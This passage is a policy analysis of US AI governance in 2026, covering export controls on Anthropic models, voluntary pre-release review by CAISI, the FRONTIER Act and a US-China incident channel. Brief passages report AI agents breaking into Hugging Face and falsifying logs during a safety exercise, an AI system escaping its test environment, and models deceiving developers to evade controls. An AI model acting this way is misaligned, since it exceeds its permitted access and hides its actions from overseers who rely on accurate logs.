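A licence requirement is least effective against theft of the weights, because thieves don't apply for licences. Preventing theft depends mainly on security at the developer's data centres. Export law can help only a little, by limiting how many foreign sites may legally hold a copy and setting security conditions for them.

A user with an ordinary account never has a copy of the model. The developer can read the user's requests, refuse some of them and close the account, so the user can't misuse the model after losing access. A licence requirement can directly reduce the risk of misuse. It helps most where developers' own checks are weak, and less at Anthropic, which already prohibits use from inside China. The people the Commerce Department most wants to exclude are also the most willing to lie about who they are, so a licence requirement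 without better identity checks would mainly stop honest customers.

Distillation also starts with accounts, but closing them doesn't remove what a Chinese developer's model has already learned from the answers it was trained on. A licence requirement would add criminal penalties and might push resellers to check their customers. It would have to apply early to matter, because developers may collect the most useful answers within weeks of a model's release. It would also have to cover every strong American model, since a developer shut out of one can turn to another, as Moonshot reportedly did.

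### How much time a denial buys

Denying access to a model is useful only until the people shut out can get something equally good. If *d* is how long the denial lasts and *g* is how long it takes for an equally able model to become available elsewhere, then

time gained ≤ the smaller of *d* and *g*

The main estimates of the gap in 2026 put *g* at four to eight months. For a model released in June, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between October and February. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking alone is six to seven months, which would mean December or January. The order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so it gained at most that much time.

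Restricting access may have gained nothing for some purposes. Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so *g* is zero for that task. For the difficult exploits that set Mythos 5 apart, *g* could be longer than eight months, because Chinese models are weakest at these. A sensible control would therefore cover the abilities that other models lack.

The gain could be larger than the formula suggests if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because denying them access would then also slow their own progress and increase *g*. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

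Extra months are most valuable when defenders can use them to remove the danger. Software flaws are the best example, because a flaw repaired on every machine is worthless to an attacker, however good the attacker's model later becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the organisations using Mythos 5 repair half of the remaining serious flaws every 60 days. After 18 days, 81 per cent of the flaws would remain, falling to 25 per cent after four months and about 6 per cent after eight. Real repairs are less regular, but the example shows why a delay of a few weeks achieves little and one of several months might achieve a lot.

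The calculation assumes that defenders have the model while attackers do not. For the first two weeks after June 12 neither had it, so the delay didn't help anyone make repairs. The June 26 arrangement made more sense because it gave Mythos 5 back to organisations that defend important systems before the public regained Fable 5. The repairs must also reach users, so delay does not help a hospital machine that nobody will ever update.

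If defenders have nothing they can fix in the meantime, delaying access to a model by a few months only postpones the harm. If a model could give someone a workable recipe for a biological weapon, the recipe would be just as dangerous when an open model supplied it six months later. Governments could use the delay to prepare vaccines or tighten the sale of materials, but that usually takes years. A short delay also does little against a military that would need several years to put a new model into service.

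The government could answer that American companies keep releasing better models, so if Commerce withheld each one for six months, adversaries would always have the previous generation while American defenders had the current one. This is a serious argument for controlling the few models with unusual hacking abilities, though each new restriction would bring the same drawbacks again.

### The cost in trust among allies

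At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at a lunch with Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it would suffer. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes the episode as the "kill switch" scenario that foreign countries had feared.

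The reaction in Canada was similar. Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos early in June, but the order ended it. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calling the decision a "massive wake-up call". Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but a customer could reasonably draw the same conclusion.

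The government can argue that it acted on an urgent warning and restored access within weeks, and that allies would have suffered too if someone had used Fable 5 to attack their banks. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, told Congress on July 14 that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Published standards would address much of the allies' complaint, since they objected to the suddenness at least as much as to the control itself, but BIS had published none for model exports by early December. An exemption for allied governments and their approved institutions would help more quickly, though it would require Washington to trust their screening.

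Allies also have few alternatives to American models. National Law Review cites estimates that the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and says that France's Mistral, the strongest developer elsewhere, is not at the frontier. This gives Washington some short-term leverage, but it also means that an ally determined to avoid American models will probably use Chinese ones.

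### Customers and Chinese open-weight models

A downloaded model keeps working no matter what its developer's government decides, which is a guarantee that an American company selling only API access cannot offer. Some national AI projects already build on Chinese models. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main SEA-LION model to a version of Qwen.

In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. This is weak evidence about the effect of the June order, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than other buyers do. Its figures also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Chinese models had also been gaining users for well over a year before Lutnick's letter.

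The government's best answer to fears of lost business is that customers who moved to Chinese models mostly did so because the models were cheap and good enough, and that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout. Chinese models also bring risks, including that companies working with their developers may violate American export law. But repeated orders would give customers another reason to switch, and lower American prices could not remove it.

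### Defenders outside the United States

The export controls most directly harmed foreign organisations that were using the models to protect themselves. The June 26 list contained American institutions, and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. A bank in Toronto runs much of the same software as a bank in New York. If the Toronto bank's engineers find and report a flaw, both banks benefit, so excluding foreign defenders also leaves Americans somewhat less protected.

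Commerce could reply that each additional partner gives an adversary another way to reach the model, citing the dispute over the South Korean telecoms company as a recent example, and that defenders still had Opus 4.8 and other capable models. Both points justify examining foreign partners before admitting them, but not excluding those that officials have examined and have no reason to suspect, especially when an open model of similar ability may reach attackers within the year.

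## Who tests frontier models and decides on their release

In the United States, developers decide when to release an AI model. No federal law requires them to have it tested or get permission first. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export law. Federal officials had already started to examine some models before release, but only with the developers' cooperation. The White House, companies and members of Congress have since proposed different ways to give others a role in release decisions, and many of them cite competition with China.

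### What the government can require now

On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, access to frontier models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop the release of a model that does badly in its tests.

CAISI's position is also insecure. Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never authorised it. A later commerce secretary could rename it again or close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the centre into law. A draft released earlier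 that month would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, but its role would have been to write voluntary guidelines and evaluate systems, not to approve releases.

President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added another form of voluntary review. It gave agencies 60 days to design a process for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as one. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give it access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

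Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so a developer that follows the whole process might keep its model from the public for longer than a month. Press accounts, such as Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), usually describe the 30 days as a review before release.

Under one clause of the order, its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models. Ten days later, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence. These two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Lutnick relied on export control, one of the existing agency powers that another clause leaves intact. Anthropic could not have sued under the first clause, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

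In June, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Officials need no legal power to make a request, but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because Commerce had just forced a competitor to switch off two models within hours. After that, a request can have much the same effect as an order, but there is no order for a court to review.

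On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. Each also promises to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to give a committee of its board responsibility for fixing any problems.

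The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits without anyone being able to compare their models. The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards, and acknowledged that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

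Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), they will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and they have until February 1, 2027, to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

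Trump can assign these officials work, but only Congress can give them new legal power over companies. The Force will also look for ways to respond better using agencies' existing powers. Those include the power Lutnick used in June, so the Force could recommend more such letters without asking Congress.

### Discretion, voluntary review and compulsory testing

The case for leaving decisions to the executive is that officials can act quickly on secret information and adapt as models change. When Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic, for example, it reserved the right to reimpose them. But developers cannot tell what would lead officials to step in. Publishing objective standards, the aim Jeffrey Kessler described to Congress in July, would make decisions more predictable but leave officials less freedom to act in an emergency.

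David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, prefers voluntary review. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that he called the June order "a game changer" after the administration shortened the review, because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. A shorter review should attract more developers and let officials see the most dangerous models early, but the developers least worried about safety have the least reason to volunteer.

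Sacks said the order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to each new version of an existing model. Within weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, whose number suggests it is just such a new version. Either GPT-5.6 was a bigger advance than its name implies or officials were using a broader test than Sacks described, and the voluntary system did not require them to explain which.

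Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat, wants Congress to make review compulsory. Mark Warner has asked why the government let companies release powerful models "without testing", which suggests he holds a similar view. Lau, Frame and Lennett report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing compulsory third-party testing. Anthropic would stand to gain, because it already pays for extensive testing and some of its competitors may not.

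Compulsory testing would not necessarily let the government decide whether a model is released. A law could make developers publish test results, admit outside testers, or wait for an official's approval, and only the last would take the decision away from them. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, comes closest to proposing official approval. According to Lau and colleagues, it wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. This would let most releases go ahead without delay, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time.

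Requiring approval before every release would be safer if the tests were good, but it would also be slow, and the agency would have a reason to be too cautious. People would blame it for an attack that used a model it had approved, but might never notice the software flaws that defenders failed to fix while waiting for a model to be approved. The June controls on Mythos 5 delayed defenders' fixes in this way.

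### The FRONTIER Act and stricter state laws

The most developed bill on model safety would require outside review but not government approval. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). These companies would have to publish safety plans, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day.

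The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its writers split it up. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

Under the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the independent organisations that review developers, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill relies heavily on this official but creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The under secretary would need staff and money from the start to do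 this work in time.

The bill defines a "critical safety incident" quite narrowly. The term covers theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The bypass that Amazon found in Fable 5 does not clearly fit any of these categories. The bill might therefore not have required Anthropic to report the problem that led to the government's most drastic action against an AI company that year.

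The sponsors have disagreed more about state laws than about these duties. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, while letting states regulate how people use them. According to Trahan's office, the bill would have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

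Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The federal rule in the June draft would have required two a year. Overriding the states would mainly have stopped them from tightening their rules when models became more dangerous or the federal rules proved inadequate.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Her changes would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

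Supporters of a uniform national rule argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. Under Trahan's version, a developer selling one product nationwide would have to satisfy the strictest state, so California legislators could in effect set the rule for everyone. Her version would protect the public better if Congress passed a weak law and left it unchanged for years. That worry is realistic, since Obernolte himself called the House's handling of the bills "a frustratingly slow process".

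Democrats were not united behind the earlier version either. Ted Lieu of California had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, but he and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that also opposed fixed chip limits, supported the draft. Trahan's revision may win back some Democrats but lose companies that backed the bill mainly for its limits on the states.

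### Rules agreed with China

American law cannot bind developers in Beijing. On September 23, 2026, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate AI guardrails with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their upcoming summit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter. The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify that each side kept to any agreement.

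Their main reason was safety. They wrote that recent incidents showed that "unregulated testing and release of AI models" threatens national and international infrastructure. They also argued that rules made by the two leading countries would become a standard for everyone else. Cantwell also wants tighter chip controls. These positions are compatible because a government can refuse to sell chips to a rival and still negotiate with it about how to test the models it has.

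The two presidents agreed that week to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

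In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing plans. He said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both topics were on the senators' list, but exchanging practices does not commit anyone to follow them, and Bessent did not mention verification.

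The incident channel depends on laws that the United States does not have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The FRONTIER Act, a domestic safety bill, would create a reporting duty of this kind, which could also help American diplomats keep a promise to China.

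Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, getting into computers in either country without permission. In 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. If such agents got into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation.

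Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on accidents that do serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, but not an attack that it ordered. The channel should therefore be most useful for accidents, provided that each side believes the other when it says an incident was accidental.

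### How rivalry affects the rules

Many people who want stronger regulation fear that competition with China prevents it. The history of the June executive order partly supports this fear. According to Mitchell, Trump was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Earlier drafts had given the government 90 days with each model. The final order cut this to no more than 30 and added the clause on compulsory licensing.

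This episode shows industry pressure more clearly than fear of China. Companies would have preferred a shorter review even if China had no AI industry. The earlier draft was also largely voluntary, so Trump did not give up a binding rule. But rivalry with China influences how officials think about delay. Clayton said of his new job that "the risk of not being first is high", and argued that leading would help the government deal with the dangers.

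Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, has cited foreign competition as a reason both to limit state regulation and to adopt guardrails. In June, she supported the Obernolte-Trahan draft so that differing state regulations would not leave the country "falling behind China". In July, after an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment, she said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". The order to Anthropic is a stronger example of rivalry leading to regulation, because Lutnick cited Chinese and Russian military intelligence when he imposed a binding restriction on an American company.

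Rivalry may also shift testing from civilian agencies to intelligence agencies and narrow its focus to hacking. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models to cover and looks only at their hacking abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in designing the process, and none of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force comes from that department. Because the NSA's tests are secret, outside researchers cannot check whether they measure the right things.

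China is probably not the main reason for this shift. Mythos had just shown that a model could find thousands of serious software flaws, and Trump's order also covers criminals and defending rural hospitals and community banks. The NSA has expertise in hacking and would have been a natural choice even without a Chinese rival. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes the order as a framework for cybersecurity and secure deployment.

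Bills in Congress would also keep a large role for civilian officials. A bill the House Science Committee considered in June would leave CAISI, the testing centre, in the Commerce Department (House Science Committee, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act would put its new under secretary there too. But the House Science bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, dropping "standards" from the name as the 2025 renaming dropped "safety".

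CAISI's tests of Chinese models raise a different worry, that evaluations will be used to compete. CAISI has repeatedly reported how far models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai trail American ones. Such findings can help American companies sell their products and help officials defend export controls. The June draft would have gone further by directing two federal agencies to promote American AI standards abroad and "counter foreign adversary influence" through coalitions that excluded China.

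But CAISI also checked an American product for danger when it tested Anthropic's safeguards before the Commerce Department let Fable 5 return. Its work on Chinese models serves safety too, because defenders need to know when attackers will be able to use a freely available model against them. CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 is hard to dismiss as propaganda, because Britain's AI Security Institute ran the tests with CAISI.

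A greater risk is that the public could end up knowing more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish everything it finds, but under the June order, officials who examine an unreleased American model must follow confidentiality and nondisclosure rules that protect the company. These rules make developers more willing to share their models.

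Finally, rivalry could make an agreement with China more urgent. Chinese models are four to eight months behind in general ability, so an American company that holds back a dangerous model may delay its spread by only that long. The September agreement on a dialogue fits that reasoning, since it was reached when the gap was this small. But the agreement is weak evidence, because neither the senators' letter nor Bessent's public remarks cited the size of the gap. An accident in one country could also affect the other, whatever the size of the gap.

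Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in the VOA report that the small gap complicates any talks on cooperation, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. American officials would not want to give up their lead, and Chinese officials would not want to accept limits just before they caught up. The small gap therefore makes an agreement to limit development more valuable but harder to reach. Neither country loses its position by warning the other about an accident, which may be why the two governments started with a channel for incidents.

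### What Washington cannot settle alone

Britain's AI Security Institute can test American models but cannot stop their release. Its influence comes from its expertise and from developers' willingness to give it access. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and it can warn British ministers about a danger even if American officials would rather not disclose it. The US government can make this work harder. Its June order on Anthropic covered every "foreign person", which on its face included British government testers.

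The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An American company that wants European customers for such models must comply even if Congress passes nothing. If Congress overrode state laws with weak federal requirements, European law could become the strictest that many American developers follow.

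Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public there, if the service could influence public opinion. The rules apply to services for people inside China, and much of what they control is political content. They were not written to protect Americans from open-weight models downloaded in the United States.

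Under a strict approval system, American officials could stop an American company from publishing a model's weights, but a Chinese developer might publish a similar model within a year. Congress can forbid federal agencies to use such a model, as it has with DeepSeek's, but it cannot recall the copies. Whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best models depends on their own interests and on Beijing. Washington therefore has a reason to discuss testing before release in the new dialogue, even if the two sides agree on little else.

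### What the new Congress can change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will then be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Maria Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees CAISI's parent agency. She could ask what officials learned from the models they tested and why they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

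Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at most 31 House Republicans to override the veto. Trump has rejected compulsory licensing but signed an accord that left open the possibility of requiring company audits by law. A bill requiring those audits therefore has a better chance than one that makes developers wait for approval.

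The FRONTIER Act, like all pending bills, will expire if it does not pass by early January. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. In the new Congress, Trahan will be in the House majority and Obernolte in the minority, so she will have less need to compromise with him. She would still need Republican support in the Senate, which may be hard to get without a Republican co-author.

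The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. More state laws might make companies more willing to accept stricter federal duties in return for a single national rule. But Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, so it offers companies much less in return than the July version did.

House Democrats have not settled who would write the bill. More than two dozen members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can draft proposals but cannot move them through the House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against such a panel to protect their jurisdictions.
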